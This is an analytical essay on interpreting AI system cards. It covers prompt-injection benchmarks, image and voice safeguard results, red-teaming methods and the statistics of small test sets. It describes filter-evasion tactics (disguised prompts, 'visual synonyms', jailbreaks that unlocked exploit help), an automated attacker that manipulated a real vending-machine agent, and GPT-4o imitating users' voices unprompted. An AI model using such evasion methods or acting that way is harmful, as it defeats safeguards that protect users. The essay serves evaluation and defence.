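Even a named benchmark can change between cards. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a 2.0% chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card, whose results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, gives 4.8% for the same model. A reader who saw only these two percentages might think Opus 5 had become less secure. The September chart also includes Qwen 3.8, which Gray Swan did not test on computer use. Most of the successful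 attacks on Fable 5.1 involved computer use, so Qwen's overall score omits what may be the hardest part of the benchmark.

Anthropic reports separate results for coding, tool use, computer use and browser use, but doesn't split them by whether the model received the malicious instruction as an image or as text. The browser test includes some attacks that arrive through screenshots and others through page text, and the results don't show how many of the 29 successful attacks came through screenshots.

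On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers had a 4.1% chance of success in computer use within 15 attempts and 0.3% in coding. Reading instructions from a picture may make the model more vulnerable, but this comparison cannot establish that because the tasks and attacks also differ. To isolate the effect of the image, testers would have to run the same task twice with the same instruction, once as page text and once visible only in the screenshot. They would also need many attempts, because at success rates this low a real difference could amount to a few successful attacks.

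## Testing the images, video and speech a model produces

A generated image arrives complete, so a developer can inspect it before the user sees it, whereas text usually appears while the model is still producing it. OpenAI relies heavily on such inspection, and its system cards for image generators report how well the model and the checks around it work together.

### The checks around an image generator

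In ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, a request must pass three checks. First, a language model reads the prompt and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's policies. A second model then examines the text together with any picture the user has uploaded. This model needs both because "remove the clothes" is an ordinary request about a photograph of a messy bedroom, but a request for a fake nude if the photograph shows a colleague.

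Finally, the second model inspects the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the policy. This can catch requests whose wording hides their purpose. For example, someone who wants a picture of a bloody corpse might ask for a man asleep in a pool of strawberry syrup. The same model enforces a special policy on biology. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI added this policy after an expert judged that a few of the earlier generator's pictures might help a novice with harmful tasks.

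OpenAI tests its image generators with these safeguards in place, but it ran GPT-6 Astra's main harmful-request tests without system-level safeguards. OpenAI explains that it now judges the risk of harmful output in the product, rather than matching content against a list of banned categories.

The resulting score better reflects what a user would encounter, but it doesn't show how safe the generator would be if the filters failed. It also can't be compared with a text model's safe completion rate measured without filters.

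### The results for Images 2.5

OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images that break its policies, and an automated test sorted the results into three outcomes. A "safe generation" is an image within policy, which can happen when the generator tones down a violent request. "Unsafe generation blocked" means the safeguards stopped the request and the user would see no image. "Unsafe generation presented" means an unsafe image got past every check.

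| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit the 3,112 prompts that OpenAI used to test Images 2.0 in April. If OpenAI used the same number here, 34 unsafe images got through for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0.

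None of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. If the counts above are right, Sunburst and Images 2.0 must have failed mostly on different prompts, because a fall from 51 to 34 would easily have been significant if Sunburst had failed only on prompts that Images 2.0 also failed. Failures may therefore be partly random, and a user who repeats a request several times may be more likely to get an unsafe image than 1.09% suggests.

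The card misleadingly labels the blocked column "higher is better". The blocked share fell significantly for both new models because they produced more safe images.

Every prompt was meant to cause a violation, so the table also can't show how often the system blocks ordinary requests, such as a battle scene for a history lesson. OpenAI has had a way to test this since March 2025, when it measured both unsafe output and over-refusal for GPT-4o's new image generation (OpenAI, 2025).

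OpenAI names more convincing fakes of real people, places and events as the new risk in Images 2.5, but the results have no separate row for deepfakes. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall under "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts and image-based requests. Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 1.64% of the prompts in that category. Because the category combines these cases, readers can't tell how many of the unsafe images were deepfakes of real people.

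### How often the safeguards miss

The card gives unsafe images as a share of all test prompts, but it doesn't give the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that got past the safeguards. The miss rate is the number of unsafe images shown divided by the sum of those shown and those blocked. For Sunburst overall, this is 1.09 ÷ (1.09 + 21.9), or 4.7%.

| Category | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: shown | Miss rate, Sunburst | Miss rate, Flare | Miss rate, Images 2.0 |
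|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% | 1% | 2% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| Extremism (very few prompts) | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6% | 11% | 10% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
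| Other | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6% | 7% | 8% |

For sexual content, the model itself produced a safe image for only about a tenth of the prompts, so safety depended almost entirely on the safeguards, which rarely failed. For wrongdoing, it produced a safe image for most prompts, but the safeguards missed more than a fifth of the unsafe images. This may be because nudity is visible, whereas a forged receipt looks just like a real one, but this is a guess because the card doesn't define the wrongdoing category.

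The wrongdoing figures are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, of which 25 led to a block and seven to an unsafe image. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%. The plausible range for sexual content ends at about 3%, so the gap between the two categories is real. The change since Images 2.0 is too small to be meaningful, at one more image for Sunburst and two more for Flare.

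Flare showed fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0 because fewer unsafe cases arose. Its safeguards were no better at catching them, and its overall miss rate was slightly higher (6.8% against 6.6%).

These miss rates may be too low. OpenAI's definition of "blocked" could include requests that the prompt check stopped before the model generated an image, and some of those might have produced harmless pictures. If half the blocked sexual requests would have done so, Sunburst's miss rate for sexual content would roughly double, to 1.2%. The overall effect is probably small, because the blocked share for Images 2.0 is 23.1%, close to the 21.1% in April, when OpenAI counted only generated images that a grader had found unsafe.

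The April card is better on this point because it gives the miss rate and the counts behind it. OpenAI let the generator produce its images, had a grader judge each one ten times and took the consensus. It then worked out which checks would have caught the unsafe images. It tested a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
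|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe images the prompt check would catch | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe images the image check would catch | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe images that both would miss | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two checks complement each other well. In standard mode, the prompt check misses 22.8% of unsafe images and the image check misses 12.7%, but only 3.9% get past both. That is not far above the roughly 2.9% expected if their failures were unrelated.

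The filters miss three times as large a share of unsafe images in thinking mode as in standard mode, but users would see unsafe images about equally often in both because thinking mode produces fewer of them. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. The unsafe images that remain probably come from better disguised requests, which are also harder for the filters to recognise.

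The miss rate is therefore a poor measure of a user's present risk, but it is useful for judging what would happen if the model's training failed. If a jailbreak made thinking mode produce unsafe images as often as standard mode does, and the miss rate stayed at 12.5%, about 2.8% of all images would be unsafe and get through, more than three times the present share.

All these figures depend on the grader, because any unsafe image it misses counts as safe. Ten judgements by the same grader reduce random mistakes but not consistent ones, such as always missing a particular hate symbol.

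### From one release to the next

Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for less than 0.9% of the test prompts in April but 1.64% in September. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase, which may come from a change to the grader, the policy or the safeguards. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% with the April figure would make the new model look worse, although it did slightly better than Images 2.0 when OpenAI tested both together.

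The same problem arises with Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on November 4, 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). Its card reports unsafe images for 1.72% of prompts with the new Sunburst and 2.14% with the new Flare, according to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). Both figures are more than 50% higher than those in the September card, but most of the apparent increase probably comes from changes in the test. OpenAI also ran the 2.5 models on the same 3,077 prompts and found no significant overall difference between them and the 2.6 models.

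None of these percentages shows how often ordinary users receive unsafe images, and Arab48 notes that OpenAI gives this warning about its test. OpenAI's services produce more than 4 billion images a week. If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, and 1.72% of those requests produced an unsafe image, users would receive about 7,000 unsafe images a week. The true number could be far higher or lower, because the cards don't estimate how common such requests are.

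### Moving pictures

Images 2.6 can also make GIFs, which are short silent animations. Checking each frame isn't enough, because the movement itself may be the violation. A hand moving toward a face could be a caress or a slap, depending on its speed. According to Arab48, OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some of them stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

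A video with sound can be harmful even when every frame is harmless. A clip of a politician at a lectern, for example, may be defamatory because of the words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a model that accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Google lists automated and human evaluations, red teaming by people and by programs, and a review before release, but it gives no safety results, so readers can't tell how the model performed.

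The card describes one strong precaution. Google has restricted Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in an existing video while it works out how to offer the feature responsibly. If the restriction holds, it protects people from this kind of deepfake more reliably than a filter that catches most attempts. Google also mentions "advanced production filters" but doesn't say how much they catch.

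Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives no safety figures, although it compares the image generator with several competitors on visual quality, editing and the accuracy of infographics, with margins of error. Its safety section lists the forbidden kinds of content and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the model the generator is based on. A safety score for that model's written answers would reveal little about the safety of the generator's images. OpenAI's image cards are incomplete, but they at least give an assessor something to check.

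### Speech

A speaking model can cause harm through its voice as well as its words. While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. Someone who could trigger this deliberately might impersonate people to commit fraud. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices made with actors. It also built a classifier that monitors the model's audio as it is generated and stops the output if the voice changes.

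In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI warned that some non-English conversations might end unnecessarily. The card doesn't give the number of clips tested.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o would identify people by their voices. The model was supposed to refuse to name a celebrity saying a random sentence, but to name Abraham Lincoln as the author when a stranger recited the opening of the Gettysburg Address. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers to legitimate requests rose from 70% to 83%. Because the card gives both figures, readers can see that the protection still had a drawback, since the released model failed about one legitimate request in six.

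OpenAI tested how GPT-4o responds to harmful spoken requests by having a synthetic voice read its text prompts aloud and grading transcripts of the model's spoken replies. The model gave safe replies to 95% of the prompts as text and 93% as speech. This let OpenAI reuse its old tests with little extra work, but synthetic speech lacks much of the emotion and background noise of real calls, and a transcript doesn't record a threatening tone or a sound effect.

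The newer tests use recordings from real users who agreed to share them. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode. It also includes a synthetic set of difficult prompts that OpenAI wrote from its policies and converted into speech. The table shows the share of safe responses in the categories that both sets cover.

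| Category | Real recordings: older model | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: older model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

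GPT-Live-1 improved much more on the synthetic prompts than on the real recordings. On emotional reliance, which concerns users becoming dependent on the model, its score rose on the synthetic prompts and fell on the real ones, though OpenAI calls the fall statistically insignificant. OpenAI also says that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that users may keep pushing for an unsafe answer. The real recordings are therefore the better guide to a voice product, although OpenAI selected them for difficulty and they don't represent ordinary use. The selection also favours the new model, because OpenAI built the set around cases its older voice models had handled badly.

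Even the test with real recordings may miss vocal cues that a transcript leaves out. OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and grades that response, but it doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live-1 received the recording or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the mental health score would not show whether the model detects that a caller is crying.

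The card has no scores for voice imitation or speaker identification. Both appear only in a list of subjects red teamers covered, with a remark that the model followed OpenAI's voice-cloning policy by default. The missing scores matter more since September, when OpenAI announced custom voices for developers in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. GPT-4o's classifier compared the model's voice with a short list of approved voices. An assessor should ask how OpenAI now decides which voices to approve, and whether it has repeated the 2024 test.

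OpenAI has since replaced GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Live-1.1. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the new models broadly match their predecessors on safety but do worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI plans to investigate the causes and improve the results in later releases. The further decline on emotional reliance makes the earlier drop on real recordings harder to attribute to chance.

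### Marks that show where a file came from

Developers also mark generated files so that other people can identify them later. OpenAI uses two methods, C2PA and SynthID. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a record of origin that websites and other software can read automatically. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, hides a watermark in the image or sound itself. The attached record is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it. OpenAI presents SynthID as a backup for when the record is lost.

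OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how well the models' watermarks survive editing. The Images 2.0 card calls the watermark "robust" without describing a test, and the Images 2.5 card announces the switch to SynthID without giving a detection rate. Google DeepMind's card for Omni Flash, which also uses SynthID, doesn't give a detection rate either.

A useful test of a watermark detector would crop, compress, recolour and photograph a large set of generated images, then report how often the detector still found the watermark after each change. It would also run the detector on genuine photographs, because a false alarm could discredit real evidence of a crime.

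A picture without a mark identifying it as AI-generated may still be fake, because its generator may not add marks or someone may have removed the mark. A working mark can help a newspaper reject a fake photograph of a riot, but it does little for a teenager depicted in a fake nude when the classmates sharing it already know it isn't real.

About three weeks after launch, OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to supported GPT-Live speech and extended its public verification tool to audio files, according to a July 31 update to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Outsiders can therefore run a basic test of whether the watermark survives re-recording, by playing a generated clip through a loudspeaker, recording it on a phone and uploading the recording to the tool.

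## Red teaming and how its findings are reported

A scored test can catch only the kinds of failure its designers anticipated. Red teamers look for other kinds, and they change their approach as they see how the model responds. They found that GPT-4o occasionally imitated users' voices.

### How a developer organises the work

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with outside testers. Staff first decide which risks matter most for the new model, then recruit testers with relevant expertise. For GPT-4, they prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For the image generator DALL·E 3, experience with misleading pictures and biased depictions was more relevant. The testers may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms.

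OpenAI then chooses which version of the model testers get. Testing a model without safeguards can reveal risks early, but that model is harder to use and may be less capable than the finished one. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the refusals and filters, though it may lack protections such as account bans. Only the released product has all the protections, and by then the public is using it too.

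Some testers get open-ended instructions to explore, while others get a topic and a description of the attacker they should imitate. Testing through a programming interface makes it easy to send thousands of prompts, while testing in the consumer app is closer to what users will experience. Testers usually record the prompt, the response, the type of harm, and a severity rating with their reasons for it.

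OpenAI's staff then compare each finding with company policy. If no policy covers it, they may write one or change how the model should behave. Some findings lead to fixes before launch. For example, testers of an early DALL·E system got around its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards.

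Other findings become repeatable tests. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI took red teamers' prompts and had GPT-4 write more like them. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model in front of the image generator refused each bad request or rewrote it into an acceptable one. Such reuse makes sense because outside red teaming is slow and expensive.

Developers also have reasons to publish less than they know. Ahmad and colleagues warn that describing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse the model. That is a good reason to withhold the successful prompts, but not the number of testers or the hours they worked.

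### GPT-4o's four phases

OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

| Phase | Red teamers | Model version | What the model took in | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text |
| 2 | 30 | With early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text |
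| 3 | 65 | With improved safeguards, including release candidates | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one. In the first phase, testers could send only one message per conversation, which ruled out attacks that build up gradually. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and held live conversations through the iPhone app in the last.

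Readers can see from this detail what the programme missed. The final phase covered audio and video, so the red teamers last worked with still photographs in phase 3. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours anyone spent, so the 65 people could have worked for a few afternoons or several months.

Some of the findings became scored tests, such as the one for naming people by their voices. OpenAI describes others only in words, without counts, as it did with the findings of the GPT-4V red teamers. It saw "anecdotal evidence" that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe, and testers could get the model to recite conspiracy theories aloud.

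### Google's short statement

Google DeepMind covers human red teaming of Gemini 3.1 Pro in one paragraph of its February 2026 card. Specialist teams from outside the development group do the testing and report high-level findings to that group. The model met the launch thresholds for child safety. It performed similarly to Gemini 3 Pro on Google's content policies generally.

Google doesn't give the thresholds, the number of testers, how long they had or an example of what they found. It mentions launch thresholds only for child safety, so a reader can't tell whether the model had to meet a fixed standard on, say, violent content. The word "similar" has the same drawback as Google's relative scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* has almost the same paragraph, which reports "similar or improved" performance compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

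The percentages in Google's safety tables come from automated tests, as Google DeepMind states again in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, and include no red-team results.

One advantage of keeping testers and developers apart is that developers who never see the test prompts can't train the model on them, even by accident. Google describes a similar arrangement in its documentation for developers. For the formal tests it runs at the end of major training stages, it strictly controls the test data and gives the training process only high-level insights.

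The brevity of the paragraph on Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to defend, because it doesn't mention the external partners or AI-assisted red teaming that Google (2025) describes using across the company. When an earlier card, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked red-team details, readers couldn't tell from the card why they were missing. Bankston, a governance expert, told Fortune that Google might not have finished testing, or might be holding the results until the full release.

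### Automated attackers and outside firms

OpenAI now does much of its red teaming with AI models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces an attacker model that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. During training, the attacker earned rewards for making other models fail, while those models earned rewards for resisting the attacks and still completing their tasks. As those models improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. OpenAI argues that people can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model this way.

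GPT-Red's attacks also work outside simulations. After practising on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

An automated attacker may find one trick that works and repeat it in thousands of variations. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier methods tended to produce either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. Its method first generates a wide range of goals, then trains an attacker to pursue them. A card that reports thousands of automated attacks should therefore also include the number of different kinds.

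OpenAI red-teamed GPT-6 Astra by rerunning known jailbreaks, varying them systematically and searching for new ones. One part of this work took the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip. That figure covers only running the model under attack. The internal searches could use the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's confidential safeguard rules, which ordinary attackers can't see.

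Four private firms also tested Astra's safeguards, using both people and programs. Their interface showed which layer of protection had blocked an attempt. Separately, Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The competitions took place months before Astra's release, so the contestants probably didn't design their attacks to beat it.

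OpenAI doesn't mention image inputs when it describes the jailbreak searches and the work of the four firms. An assessor of a multimodal model should ask whether the attackers could use images.

### What a successful attack shows, and what a failed search shows

One successful attack proves that the version tested, with the safeguards it had at the time, can fail, and good scores on other tests don't change that. The developer still has to find out how easily the attack can be repeated and how much harm it could do.

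A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than one that finds a problem. Google DeepMind researchers noted in a case study for *AI Red Teaming* (2023), published by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, that the results of manual testing depend on the tester's creativity and that a serious problem can go unnoticed.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human attackers shows how much people can miss. In a copy of an existing competition, both tried to plant malicious instructions for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. So in at least 71% of the scenarios, the human testers missed a working attack. OpenAI doesn't state how much time or how many attempts each side had, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better attacker for the same effort.

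The Astra results show the same problem. OpenAI reports that the four outside firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria. An attack counted only if it unlocked help that the policies block and left the model capable enough to do the task well, so the firms may have found lesser jailbreaks that didn't count. OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them.

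A reader who saw only the firms' result could conclude that Astra had no such weakness. The internal team may have succeeded because it had better access or more computing power, or because the firms started after the repairs. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent or which version they attacked, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

Automated searches can also miss weaknesses. OpenAI used a version of GPT-Red to attack dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra. In each of 100 series of attacks, GPT-Red revised a malicious email using feedback from the previous attempt. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, but human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and retested them, but it acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, most of which take considerable preparation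 to exploit.

Attempts within a series also resemble one another, so the 2,638 attempts are closer, as evidence, to 100 separate trials than to 2,638. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test used a relatively familiar kind of attack.

### Why the findings are not rates

Red teamers choose prompts they think might cause a failure. A tester who finds a weakness may send forty variations of the same request, while another tester may stop after two. The share of attempts that succeed therefore depends on the testers' choices as well as the model, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see a failure.

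OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows how much the source of the prompts matters. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had attacked GPT-4o's image generator. It also tested the generator with prompts written by a model and prompts based on real-world use. The table gives the results with all safeguards on.

| Source of the prompts | No unsafe output | Legitimate requests not refused |
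|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red teaming | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 93.2% | 99.3% |

The system wrongly refused 14.4% of legitimate requests in the red-team set but only 0.7% in the real-world set. Taking the first figure as typical would overstate the problem about twentyfold. Doing the same for unsafe output would understate it, because the system produced unsafe output on 2.9% of the red-team prompts and 6.8% of the real-world ones. OpenAI doesn't explain why the rate was lower for the red-team prompts, when one would expect deliberate attacks to produce more unsafe output. The real-world prompts contained only text and may have covered a different mix of subjects.

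OpenAI takes the similar results for human and automated red teaming as a sign that its policies work consistently. The results are some evidence of that, but a replayed conversation is an easier test than a live attacker because the saved messages can't adapt to the new model's replies.

### Using the same attacks for training and testing

A successful attack is useful for training the next model and for testing it, but using it for both can make the test score misleading, as with GPT-4V's image synonyms. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this if a program wrote hundreds of variations on the same idea and some ended up in both the training and test sets.

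Splitting the material between training and testing by attacker is safer, because the test then includes methods the model wasn't trained on. OpenAI did this in Astra's fixed jailbreak test, where a held-out attacker wrote half the prompts. OpenAI doesn't report the two halves separately, but a reader can use the totals to calculate limits on the result for each half.

Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology requests overall, so it must have refused at least 94.6% of the held-out half, even if all its failures were there. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% overall, so it can't have refused more than 11.6% of that half. Astra's improvement therefore extended to an attacker it hadn't trained against.

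The same calculation is inconclusive for cybersecurity, where OpenAI reports overall refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the held-out half, Astra's rate could be as low as 83%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. Astra could therefore have done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol against the new attacker. This is unlikely, but OpenAI could rule it out by publishing the refusal rates for the held-out half.

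OpenAI also ran a harder test in which attackers adapt over several messages, and a model passes only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training too and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with. Astra did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence that its resistance carries over to new methods. Still, OpenAI built or chose all these attackers, and people outside the company may think of methods that none of them use.

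### What a card should state

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose which versions they tested and when, the subjects covered, the testers' backgrounds and some examples that influenced decisions. Their list omits effort, although a search that finds no problems means little unless readers know how much effort went into it. The table adds effort and several other items an assessor needs, and applies them to the three cards.

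| What the card should state | GPT-4o, 2024 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the testers were and how many | Yes | Partly: specialist teams, no number | Partly: four firms unnamed, no number of people |
| Which version and safeguards they attacked | Yes, by phase | No | Partly: safeguards described, but not whether the firms tested before or after repairs |
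| What access and tools they had | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much time or effort they spent | Partly: dates, no hours | No | Partly: computing time for one internal search, no hours for the firms |
| Which subjects and types of input they covered | Yes | Partly: policy areas only | Partly: subjects, but not whether jailbreaks used images |
| What counted as a successful attack | No | No | Partly: criteria, but no cut-off |
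| What they found, including problems that remain | Partly: descriptions without counts | No | Partly: general descriptions |
| What the developer did with the findings | Yes | Partly: high-level findings went to the developers | Yes |
| Whether test attacks were separate from training | No | No | Partly: half from a held-out attacker, with no separate score |

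## Working out how much a reported score supports

A percentage in a system card is a count of graded responses divided by a total. A reader who knows both numbers can work out how much chance might have affected the result. Cards often leave out the total, but readers can sometimes infer it from the percentage's decimals.

### Recovering the number of prompts

OpenAI's GPT-4V card gives no sample size for its refusal tests. It reports that the model refused requests for illicit advice 97.2% of the time, and that its rate of correct refusal style rose from 44.4% to 72.2%. With 36 prompts, those figures would be 35, 16 and 26 responses. A set of 36 is the smallest that can produce 97.2%, because one failure in a smaller set gives a lower percentage.

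This is an inference, and larger sets fit too. Any multiple of 36 works, as does 500 (486, 222 and 361 responses). But a set of 72 works only if all three counts happened to be even. If the set was very large, each style rate could have been any of the 1,001 values from 0.0% to 100.0%, and only 37 of those are rounded thirty-sixths. The chance that both rates would be among those 37 is roughly 1 in 700, so the set size is most likely 36 or a small multiple of it.

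For ungrounded inference, the card's 7.5%, 50% and 100% match 3, 20 and 40 out of 40, but the evidence for 40 prompts is weaker here. Any even number of prompts can give 50% and any number can give 100%, so the estimate depends on the 7.5%. Multiples of 40 also fit all three scores, as does 106.

The number of prompts matters because a different sample of similar requests would have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

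| Test | Possible number of prompts | Refused | Exact 95% interval for the true refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit advice | 36 | 35 | 85.5% to 99.9% |
| Illicit advice | 72 | 70 | 90.3% to 99.7% |
| Illicit advice | 500 | 486 | 95.3% to 98.5% |
| Ungrounded inference | 40 | 40 | 91.2% to 100% |
| Ungrounded inference | 80 | 80 | 95.5% to 100% |

If the set had 36 prompts, the true failure rate for illicit advice could be anywhere from about one in 1,400 to one in seven. The 100% score for ungrounded inference would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 9%.

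The formula in most introductory textbooks doesn't work here. It gives a range of 91.9% to 102.6% for 35 out of 36, and a margin of error of zero for 40 out of 40. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that these intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, are unreliable on small test sets. Wilson intervals, which use a different standard formula, are much more reliable. For 35 out of 36, the Wilson interval is 85.8% to 99.5%, close to the exact one. An assessor should be suspicious of a plain plus-or-minus margin beside a score near 100%.

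A small prompt set can still establish a large change. If the ungrounded-inference set had 40 prompts, the number of refusals in the right style rose from 3 to 20. By a standard test, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is below 1 in 10,000. Forty prompts would therefore be enough to show that training changed the model's refusal style, but too few to show that its refusals almost never fail.

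These intervals account only for sampling error. They apply to the requests the reader cares about only if the test prompts resemble those requests, which is doubtful when the prompts are text with a word or two replaced by pictures.

### When a card reports zero

In its results for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that both new generators showed an unsafe image for 0.00% of the extremism prompts, compared with 2.56% for the older Images 2.0. The 2.56% figure equals 1/39, and among sets of fewer than 300 prompts, only those whose size is a multiple of 39 can produce it. The other extremism percentages also fit a set of 39, where 84.6% would be 33 prompts and 15.4% would be 6.

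Suppose that the true unsafe rate on prompts like these is *p*. The chance of getting through 39 of them without an unsafe image is (1 − *p*)³⁹. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 7.4%.

So a generator that showed an unsafe image for about one such prompt in 14 would still get a perfect result one time in 20. The one-in-14 figure is a one-sided bound, since only the upper limit is in doubt. The two-sided method in the table above would give 9.0%.

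A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 39 prompts it gives 7.7%, slightly more conservative than the exact answer. A developer therefore needs about 300 prompts without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for a claim that it is below 0.1%.

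### Differences that are "not statistically significant"

If the extremism set had 39 prompts, the improvement from 2.56% to zero came from one image. The McNemar test OpenAI used counts only the prompts on which the two systems had different outcomes. If the systems are equally safe, each of those prompts is like a coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time, so a difference can't be significant at the 5% level unless the outcomes differ on at least six prompts.

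Images 2.0 failed on only one extremism prompt, so even a perfect successor could not have been statistically significantly better. A successor could also have failed on five prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely, about 13% of the set, without the decline being statistically significant. Readers can therefore learn very little from the absence of a significant difference in this category. OpenAI does warn in the card that the varying sample sizes affect precision.

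The same arithmetic applies to text. GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 for extremism on difficult conversations, down from its predecessor's 1.000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for that model's August update, reports extremism scores of 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which fit 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. If the April test of GPT-5.5 also used 53 conversations, the model failed on four and its predecessor on none. An exact paired test would not find that difference significant, but a 7.5% failure rate would matter if it were real.

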